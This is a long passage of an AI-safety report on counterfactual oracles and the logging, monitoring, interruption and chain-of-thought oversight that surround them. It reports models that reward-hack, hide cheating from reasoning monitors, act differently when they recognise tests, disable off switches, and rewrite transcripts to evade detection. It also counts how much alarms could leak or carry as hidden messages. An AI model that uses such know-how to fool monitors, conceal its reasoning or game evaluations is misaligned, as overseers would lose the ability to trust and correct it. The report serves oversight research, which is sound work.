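The operators could avoid keeping a full log by storing only the question and any other inputs, the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and the exact version of the model. After scoring, they would rerun the model with them to reproduce the original run, and inspect that copy.

Storing only what is needed to replay a run saves a lot of space if the inspectors want activations. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token, or 13 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 tokens. Replay also lets inspectors use tools that didn't exist when the oracle gave its answer. But someone could use the stored ingredients, including the weights, to recompute the hidden answer early, so these ingredients need the same seal as a log.

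The storage saving can disappear if the oracle keeps learning, because the operators then need a copy of the weights used in each run. A network of about 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. If the oracle were updated after each of 500 erased episodes, the weights would fill 70 terabytes, compared with 6.5 terabytes for the activations. These sizes are this report's own estimates. Replay makes more sense if the operators update the oracle only a few times a year.

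A bigger difficulty is that language models often give different answers to the same question. Setting a model's "temperature" to 0 makes it always pick the most probable next token, which should make its answers identical, but in practice they often vary. Horace He and colleagues explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines.

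Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. According to the passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the main cause of the variation is the changing size of the batches in which a server handles requests from several users together. Batch size changes with demand, which can change the order of the sums and so shift the results slightly. Many engineers had instead blamed the varying order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

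The post reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different answers. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* adds that all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs went one way and 8 the other. An inspector who replayed an oracle's run under such conditions might study the reasoning behind an answer that the oracle never gave. That replay would also fail to match a published hash, even if nobody had tampered with anything.

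The lab fixed this by rewriting the model's basic operations to give the same result for any batch size. All 1,000 runs then produced the same answer, but the model ran more slowly. Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34% in its web page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). That matters a lot for a chatbot with millions of users but very little for an oracle that answers a few hundred questions a day.

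An oracle's operators may not need the fix. Since the trouble comes mostly from varying batches, they can run the oracle on a dedicated machine that always processes one question at a time, then replay the run with the same hardware and software. Alternatively, they can seal the full text of the run, which takes up only tens of kilobytes, and feed it back through the model later. The model no longer chooses any words, so rounding can't change the text, and the activations come out almost the same. Sealing the text would be more robust, since it still works when the old hardware is gone.

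### Why operators can't count on deletion

If safety depends on nobody ever reading a log, the operators must be free to destroy it. OpenAI's experience in court suggests that they may not be. The New York Times sued the company in late 2023 over its use of news articles, and other publishers later joined. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request for a blanket order to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, but granted a renewed request in May. The order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it.

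OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains.

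Courts also ordered OpenAI to show logs to its opponents. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text.

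In July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations and continued deleting them after the preservation order. They want the court to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work, and to instruct the jury accordingly. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate how the other side in a later lawsuit may argue that sealed logs destroyed on a schedule were incriminating.

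It is safer to assume that every log will survive and eventually be read. An order to preserve logs does no harm by itself, since the operators can keep them sealed for years. If an order forces them to disclose logs before scoring, that is a leak, and they should treat the affected episodes as read, giving no reward and not training on them. This is safe if the order covers all logs regardless of their contents. If something in the hidden answer prompted the disclosure, the oracle could influence which episodes count, and under the squared-error rule it would gain by having its worst forecasts thrown out.

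In the European Union, the AI Act will require some operators to keep logs even without a lawsuit. "High-risk" systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both periods are subject to other laws, especially on data protection.

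The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) currently sets the duties to start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A medical risk score might well fall into one of these groups, but an oracle that forecasts company profits probably would not.

A six-month minimum retention period rules out destroying logs early but allows sealing them. Article 12 requires records that help identify risks and monitor the system, but this needn't mean someone reads every answer immediately. The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, order operators under its supervision to retain data and give access to their systems, and fine them if they refuse. An operator who expects such an order could offer the regulator the encrypted log and its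 hash immediately, and the key after scoring. Whether a regulator would accept this is untested.

### Logs that train later models

A log can influence the outcome without any human reading it. Developers train new models on large collections of text, and a program that gathers a company's own records for this purpose could include an oracle's logs. The new model would then learn from the hidden answers in those logs, and people would act on the new model's answers.

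If a forecast takes five years to resolve, the company may train several models before the system can score it. If the log enters any of those models' training data, that is a leak in the usual sense, even if everyone has followed the rules. The seal therefore has to keep out both people and the programs that collect training data.

After scoring, a myopic oracle has nothing to gain from what later models learn from its logs, but an oracle that cares about later episodes might write to influence those models instead of people. A slight slant across thousands of logs could be enough, and an inspector who reads only a few might notice nothing. A guarantee that such an oracle's output goes unread must therefore also rule out training on it. Deleting the logs after training doesn't help, because the new model's weights already reflect them.

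Even an honest oracle's logs can mislead its successor. In the company example with a base profit of 6, the oracle forecasts 6, and its logs record a profit of 6 when the forecast was erased and 7.8 when it was read. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a successor that learns from all the recorded profits will start out predicting 7.78. If each model publishes its starting forecast and the next learns from its logs in the same way, the earlier company formula gives starting forecasts of 8.84 for the third model and 9.47 for the fourth. Further training on erased episodes would bring each of them back towards 6, but people would be reading inflated forecasts until it did.

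Developers can put a unique random string in every log so that filters can find the log and remove it from training data. If a finished model can complete one of the strings, some logs were left in its training data, although a model that can't may still have learned from them. Developers can also build the successor's training data without anything the old oracle wrote, because the successor needs only the question and the recorded result from each erased episode.

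## Watching a run live and stopping it

A log can stay sealed until the reward is final, but a live monitor has to act while the outcome is still open. Even a monitor that can only raise an alarm, and passes on none of the oracle's words, can reveal something about the output, because people notice when a run stops. If a program halts a run because the hidden forecast of a company's profit looks strange, the staff can infer that the oracle predicted something unusual for that company.

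How much they learn depends on how rare the alarm is. If it goes off in one run out of a hundred, each alarm carries log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, as much information as learning which of a hundred equally likely options was chosen. A run without an alarm carries only about 0.014 bits.

### Counting bits

The low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends on this kind of counting. People read every answer and the oracle earns reward for its answers, but it can only choose from a list the designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, it answers only yes or no. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only answers shorter than that.

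Suppose the designers settle on 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so the operators might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is safe by itself, but together they form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. If the operators can score the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second, neither gains by supplying half of a dangerous message. If they can only score the two together, both gain when the combined message gets them released. A single oracle that cared about later questions could spread a message over several answers in the same way, so the reward must cover only one episode.

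A very short answer can still decide an outcome. Suppose people ask an oracle which of the 26 fictional companies will make the largest profit, and the company it names then makes 30% more. Company 1 makes 25 without being named. Company 6 makes 20, or 26 if named. Any of the first six companies would make the largest profit if named, and picking one of 26 takes only 4.7 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke, whose paper does not include this example, recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

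An alarm works like a yes-or-no answer that the oracle gives in every episode. Only erased episodes matter here, because people read the other answers anyway. Over 1,000 erased episodes, the alarms can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, so they can carry up to 1,000 bits, or about 60 tokens of text. If the operators allow at most ten alarms, the number of patterns falls to about 2.7 × 10²³, which is 78 bits, or fewer than five tokens. The table compares some other arrangements. (All these limits were worked out for this report, assuming runs of 10,000 tokens.)

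| What people see over 1,000 erased episodes | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| The exact token at which each alarm went off | 13,300 bits |
| Which runs set off an alarm | 1,000 bits |
| Which runs set off an alarm, with at most ten alarms | 78 bits |
| Which run set off an alarm, with at most one alarm | 10 bits |
| Only the total number of alarms, after the last run | 10 bits |
| Only the total, with at most ten alarms | 3.5 bits |

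When an alarm goes off can reveal far more information than the alarm itself. Operators can avoid this by having the monitor give one verdict at a fixed time. They also need a rule for what happens when the alarms reach the cap of ten. Halting all remaining runs is safer than continuing without a monitor, and it reveals nothing new to anyone who has counted the alarms.

An oracle could reach these limits only if it had perfect control over the alarm and a reason to send a message across many episodes. A myopic oracle has no such reason. The danger with a myopic oracle is what people do after a single alarm, and a cap on the total doesn't limit that.

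### Adding noise

Differential privacy is another way to limit what an alarm reveals. Computer scientists developed it for publishing figures from private records, such as medical files. The publisher adds random noise to each figure so that changing any one record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor, written e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

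In an online discussion about uses for counterfactual oracles, a commenter proposed limiting how much any one message could affect what operators learn from an oracle's output. The oracle would predict the messages that people would send back from a world where its answer stayed hidden. In the commenter's example, operators sample a hundred of these messages, and ten were written by a hostile AI that had since taken over. If changing one message alters the probability of any result by at most 1%, ten hostile messages can raise it by at most about 10%, since 1.01¹⁰ = 1.105. Operators could then safely ask how many of the messages a simple text program classifies as panicked.

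Wei Dai objected that this constraint seemed to rule out many desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all the ones Wei Dai had proposed, and that counting panicked messages didn't seem very useful. The commenter replied that operators could ask for something like a trading strategy that stays profitable even if some of the messages are fake. That might work when many messages inform one decision, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single detailed answer, because the noise would scramble it.

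A live alarm has the same problem. It is useful only because it depends on the answer, and noise weakens that dependence. Suppose the monitor reports the opposite of its real verdict one time in four. The limit for 1,000 episodes falls from 1,000 bits to 189, but the monitor now stops a quarter of the runs it classifies as harmless and lets through a quarter of those it classifies as dangerous. To lower the limit to 7 bits, it would have to reverse its verdict 45% of the time.

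Noise works better on a total that the operators see after many episodes. With ε = 0.1, the noise would typically shift the total by 10 or 15. The operators could still tell a hundred alarms from none, but they would learn very little about whether any particular run had set one off. The total would therefore help them decide whether to keep using the oracle, but not when to stop a run.

### What an agent learns from being stopped

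Stopping a run can also change what an AI learns. In Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut down the robot outside and carry it indoors. These interruptions cut the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor boxes more important. An agent could learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

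Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions with ones the designers have chosen, such as stepping back from a cliff. They prove that some learning methods are already safely interruptible.

One of them is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

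r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action a′ the agent could take next, so the update uses the best one even if a person has just forced the agent to do something else. In the warehouse, the robot would still credit a trip outside with the full value of the box.

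A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, so the interruptions lower its estimate and the robot learns to avoid the rain. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted behaviour.

Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If people always interrupted it in the same place, it would never learn what happens next. The designers therefore have to let some interruptions fail at random, less and less often as training goes on, so an emergency stop might not work when it is needed.

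*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference between the two methods to which behaviour they learn about. Sarsa learns the value of the behaviour it is following, whereas Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong, because a corrected Sarsa still learns about its own behaviour but ignores interruptions as Q-learning does. Whether a method ignores interruptions depends on which equation its estimates end up satisfying.

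Their theory covers any overseer who changes what an agent does, including one who tries to interpret a network's activations and lets it proceed only if satisfied. In one experiment, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each case. If the agent chooses the real task, an overseer first tests its behaviour in simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

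| Learning method | What the agent learned to do | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and corrected Sarsa | Choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw, so that the overseer aborts it | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation, which has no overseer, and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which search for whatever behaviour scores highest | Complete the task in simulation but exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

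Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the overseer. In another test, Q-learning and corrected Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two methods learned to disable it. But ignoring interference also has a drawback. The agents that left the off switch alone drank a bottle of whisky on their route, which gave a small reward but made their later moves mostly random.

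The results come from tiny artificial worlds, but they show that the training method can determine whether an agent adapts to its overseer. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models with rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these among the methods that aren't safely interruptible by default, though a simple change can sometimes make them so.

### What a stopped episode should count for

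An oracle gives one answer per episode, so stopping it usually ends the episode instead of redirecting the next action. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent gets less reward when someone ends a trial early, and that switching off its learning at that moment doesn't restore the lost reward. The operators therefore have to decide how much reward to assign to a stopped episode.

A reward of 0 can give an oracle that plans a reason to set off the alarm or to avoid it, depending on the scoring rule. Under the squared-error rule, 0 is a perfect score, so the oracle would gain by setting off the alarm. If the rule instead pays 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an oracle that is right 80% of the time expects 0.6 and would lose that by setting off the alarm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* aims for an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. A reward of 0 achieves this only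 if the oracle expected to score 0 anyway. Dropping the episode from training gives an oracle that plans the same incentives, because the oracle earns nothing from that episode.

Dropping stopped episodes from training can also favour behaviour that raises no alarm, even if the oracle doesn't plan at all. To use invented figures, suppose 10% of its answers are manipulative, in two equally common styles, and the monitor catches 90% of one style and 10% of the other. The operators discard every run that the monitor stops and train the next version to imitate the rest. After three rounds, manipulative answers have fallen from 100 per thousand to 39, while alarms have fallen from 50 per thousand to 4. The monitor caught half of the manipulative answers at the start and now catches a tenth, because nearly all that remain are in the style it detects badly. The oracle has improved, but operators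 who judge by the alarms would greatly overestimate how much.

Discarding runs can also have the opposite effect. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between two routes. The first is worth 1/2. The second is worth 2/3 when it avoids a bad state, but it sometimes leads there, so its average is 1/3. If people interrupt the agent whenever it enters the bad state and delete the whole episode, the remaining data make the second route look worth 2/3. The agent then switches to that route, and people have to interrupt it more often.

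In that example, the interruptions remove the evidence that a choice turns out badly, while in the example of the two styles they remove the behaviour itself from the data that the next version imitates. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the AI learns and which runs people stop, and an operator may not know in advance which effect will be stronger.

If the oracle has finished its answer, the operators can avoid both effects by keeping the answer sealed and scoring it as usual, but if the monitor stops the run halfway, there is no answer to score. Orseau and Armstrong mention Armstrong's earlier proposal to compensate an agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. For an oracle, the compensation could be its average score on similar questions, but an oracle that expected to do worse than average would still gain from being stopped.

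### Monitors inside and outside the seal

Scoring a stopped episode as usual is safe only if the alarm hasn't changed the outcome, and whether it has depends on who learns of the alarm. In Boxed Myopic AI, the sealed-room design, an outside viewer breaks the seal even if they can see only an alarm light. A monitor inside the room avoids this if it can only end the episode, as the operator's button does, because the reward is then final before anyone outside learns of the alarm.

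A counterfactual oracle's answer may need to stay sealed for months, for example until a company publishes the profit the oracle was asked to predict. A monitoring program inside the seal reads the hidden answer, can keep it from reaching the scorer, and writes its findings to the sealed log. People outside must not be able to tell whether a run was stopped.

| | Monitor inside the seal | Monitor outside the seal |
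|---|---|---|
| What people learn before scoring | Nothing, if all runs look alike | At least that something looked wrong |
| Who responds | A program following fixed rules | People who can investigate |
| What a false alarm does | Withholds one answer from the scorer | May also affect the outcome |
| What happens if the monitor itself is faulty | Nobody may find out for months | People can notice and repair it |

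If the random draw comes after the answer, nobody knows during a run whether it will become an erased episode. An outside monitor would raise its alarms either way. An inside monitor can stop the run at once but withhold the alarm until the draw. People then get the alarm along with the answer if the draw makes it a read episode, and otherwise both stay sealed.

Some dangers need an immediate response, such as signs that the oracle is attacking the computers it runs on. Operators can keep an outside alarm for these, with a low cap on the number of alarms, and accept that each alarm leaks some information. Catching an oracle that is breaking out is worth spoiling a forecast.

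The European Union's AI Act may limit how much operators can rely on an inside monitor. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stop button is compatible with the seal, because someone who presses it during a fire or a power failure reveals nothing about the hidden answer. Spotting anomalies in an erased answer is harder to reconcile with the seal, since it seems to require seeing something that depends on the answer. An operator could argue that nobody uses an erased answer, so there is no decision to override, and that people can examine the same oracle's answers in the 99 out of 100 episodes where they aren't erased. The argument seems reasonable,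 but regulators haven't had to rule on it because the duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Whether a model can tell when it is in a test

That argument also assumes that the oracle behaves the same way in both kinds of episode. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that its measure of interruptibility can fail if an agent knows in advance whether someone will interrupt it. Similarly, an oracle that knew which answers people would read could behave well in erased episodes and differently in the rest. Nobody has built an oracle to test this, but language models are getting better at a similar task, distinguishing tests from real use.

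Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a test. The scores are AUROCs, meaning the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three big commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

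Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the questions raise the subject. They assume the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They also found that 11% of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written the transcript, so models may do well in such tests partly by recognizing a writing style.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two versions, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone reading only the transcripts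 would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools could make up for this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning text. Without further instructions, it printed the sign for 91% of questions from a standard knowledge test, 8% of ordinary conversations, and no prompts from a well-known set of harmful requests. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with ten probes, 22 versions of a tool that lists likely words, and activation oracles. None did so reliably, even though the model used conspicuous cues.

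By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with AUROC above 0.7. The two results are compatible because a probe can separate two sets of prompts by any feature that differs between them, even if the model never concluded that it was being tested.

The effect on behaviour is less clear, and the studies point in different directions:

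- Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.
- A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.
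- Anthropic's reviewers used interpretability tools on audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of them. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As cheema complains, this doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.
- In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it barely moved, from 57% to 53%. These results come from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, who calls them very tentative.
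- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

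The last two findings may not conflict, because peralice's sentence also gave a hint about what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that a model's idea of what its graders want matters more than the fact that it is being tested. The studies measured whether models recognize tests, not whether they notice a live monitor, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring.

A counterfactual oracle that could recognise read episodes would have no reason to be honest in them, because it gets no reward for them. Suppose it assigns probability p to an answer being scored, and an honest answer would score h where a dishonest one would score u. Honesty then raises its expected reward by only p(h − u). If one episode in a hundred is erased, h = 0.7 and u = 0.1, the gain is 0.006. If some cue lowers p to one in ten thousand, the gain is 0.00006. A perfect reward-maximiser would still answer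 honestly for any gain above zero, but a trained network that had picked up even a weak second aim might not. If the oracle were certain that an answer would be read, p would be 0, and its accuracy in erased episodes would be very little evidence of its accuracy in the answers people read.

Developers of ordinary models try to make their tests look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one method, in which OpenAI has a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that the difficulty of making tests realistic is hard to escape, because checking any measure of a model's awareness of being tested also requires data from real deployment.

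The counterfactual oracle has an advantage here, because if the draw comes after its answer, it cannot detect whether the episode will be erased. Operators can lose this advantage by running a monitor only in episodes they have already chosen to erase. A slower response or a different machine could reveal the choice to the oracle, so the monitor has to run identically in every episode.

The draw also lets the operators open the erased answers once the rewards are final and check whether they differ from the ones people read. Suppose 10% of the read answers contain some feature, such as advice nobody asked for. With 500 erased answers, the operators would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. The comparison covers only the features somebody thinks to measure.

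## Training on what monitors find

Several AI developers let people and monitors read a language model's chain of thought but have a policy against scoring it in training. This policy rules out penalising a plan to cheat that a monitor has caught, even though that seems a natural way to train such plans away.

A counterfactual oracle's hidden answer has to stay away from people who could affect the scored outcome. Under this policy, the chain of thought has to stay away from the scorer instead. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning text and o for the final output. The policy requires that

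R(x, z, o) = R(x, o)

which means that rewriting the reasoning never changes the reward if the output stays the same. A thousand engineers can read z without breaking this condition, as long as nothing they learn finds its way back into R.

Hiding an answer stops an oracle from gaining by manipulating people. Leaving the reasoning unscored keeps it useful as evidence, but it doesn't protect readers from persuasive text. An oracle that reasons in writing therefore needs both measures.

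### Why unscored reasoning is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for this policy. It is a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning.

On hard tasks that need long chains of reasoning, a model has to reason in text. Activations pass through its layers in only one direction, so to build on a result from a late layer, it has to write something down and read it back. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write from human language. Models also tend to reason in text on easier tasks, though they could often manage without it.

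A model's written reasoning can also be candid, provided that training ignores it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model tries that earns reward. When the reasoning isn't graded, it affects reward only through the answer it leads to, much as activations do. A model may learn not to admit cheating in its answers, because graders read those, and still write "Let's hack" in its reasoning, where doing so doesn't lower its reward.

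### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose a model earns 1 for code that passes its tests. It can attempt the problem honestly, which works 40% of the time, or write code that recognises the tests, which always works. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 90% of the cheats that the model mentions there, 5% of the cheats it doesn't mention, and 2% of honest attempts. Each flag costs the model a fixed penalty. The average rewards are then as follows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

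| Penalty | Honest attempt | Cheat that the model mentions | Cheat that it doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −8.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 | −0.10 | −21.50 | −0.25 |

With a penalty of 1 or 10, the model does best by cheating and not mentioning it. Honest work is the best choice only when the penalty is above 20, and only because the monitor still flags silent cheats a little more often than honest work. If the model learns to make silent cheats look identical to honest work, so that the monitor flags 2% of each, no penalty can make honest work the best choice.

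Silence is probably easier to learn as well, because leaving out a sentence is a smaller change in behaviour than solving problems that the model currently fails.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first large demonstration of the risk of training on what monitors find, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that training directly against a monitor of reasoning can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read. Because of this finding, OpenAI has maintained a policy against grading reasoning directly.

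Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced the same fault so they could try to repair it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to pass visible tests on short Python problems while evading a monitor. In the version they selected, 86% of the solutions were cheats, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those.

A test that Anthropic reported in April 2026 gives some idea of how well a monitor detects cheating that a model tries to hide. Claude Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of cheating to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheat often enough to rate it as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below that level. Anthropic considers the 50-edit version unrealistic because it doesn't train against this monitor, but a developer who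 did would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating reached the written reasoning by accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- Features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions.
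- Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent.
- The share of cheats that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the scorer's access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in cheating, which might have happened during training anyway.

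The 61% figure overstates the concealment. Suppose the features in the solutions track the number of cheats, so that 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end. On that assumption, unmentioned cheats rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. (Google's report does not include this calculation.) The model still mentioned most of its cheats, apparently in fewer words. But a developer who tracked those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter.

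One small run can't establish how quickly this happens in general, and developers may not have the right test when it does. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its reasoning text than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. OpenAI says such control is a concern because a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is monitoring it may look safer in tests than it is. It is unknown whether a training error contributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

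### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic found that a technical error had let its reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

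Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases of exposed chain of thought (CoT). A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Claude Opus 4 to its oversight, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

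Anthropic's later tests of Mythos Preview gave mixed results. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so its choice of words contained no useful hidden information. But in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. A similar internal test showed no clear change.

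These results can't isolate the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors in many ways, and Opus 4.6, the obvious comparison, had the same error in its training. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports similar accidents during reinforcement learning (RL). A new automated system found that graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

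Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses a draft that OpenAI shared with it. A grader that could accidentally read the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. To check for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

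*Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25, and one that catches 80% while clearing 90% gets 0.72. The score measures common behaviour well but barely reflects rare thoughts.

Redwood illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That is 15 episodes per million across the whole training run. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model might stop mentioning the wish without any change in the score. If the run produced ten trillion tokens, which Redwood considers possible, those episodes would still amount to about 150 million tokens of training against one kind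 of thought.

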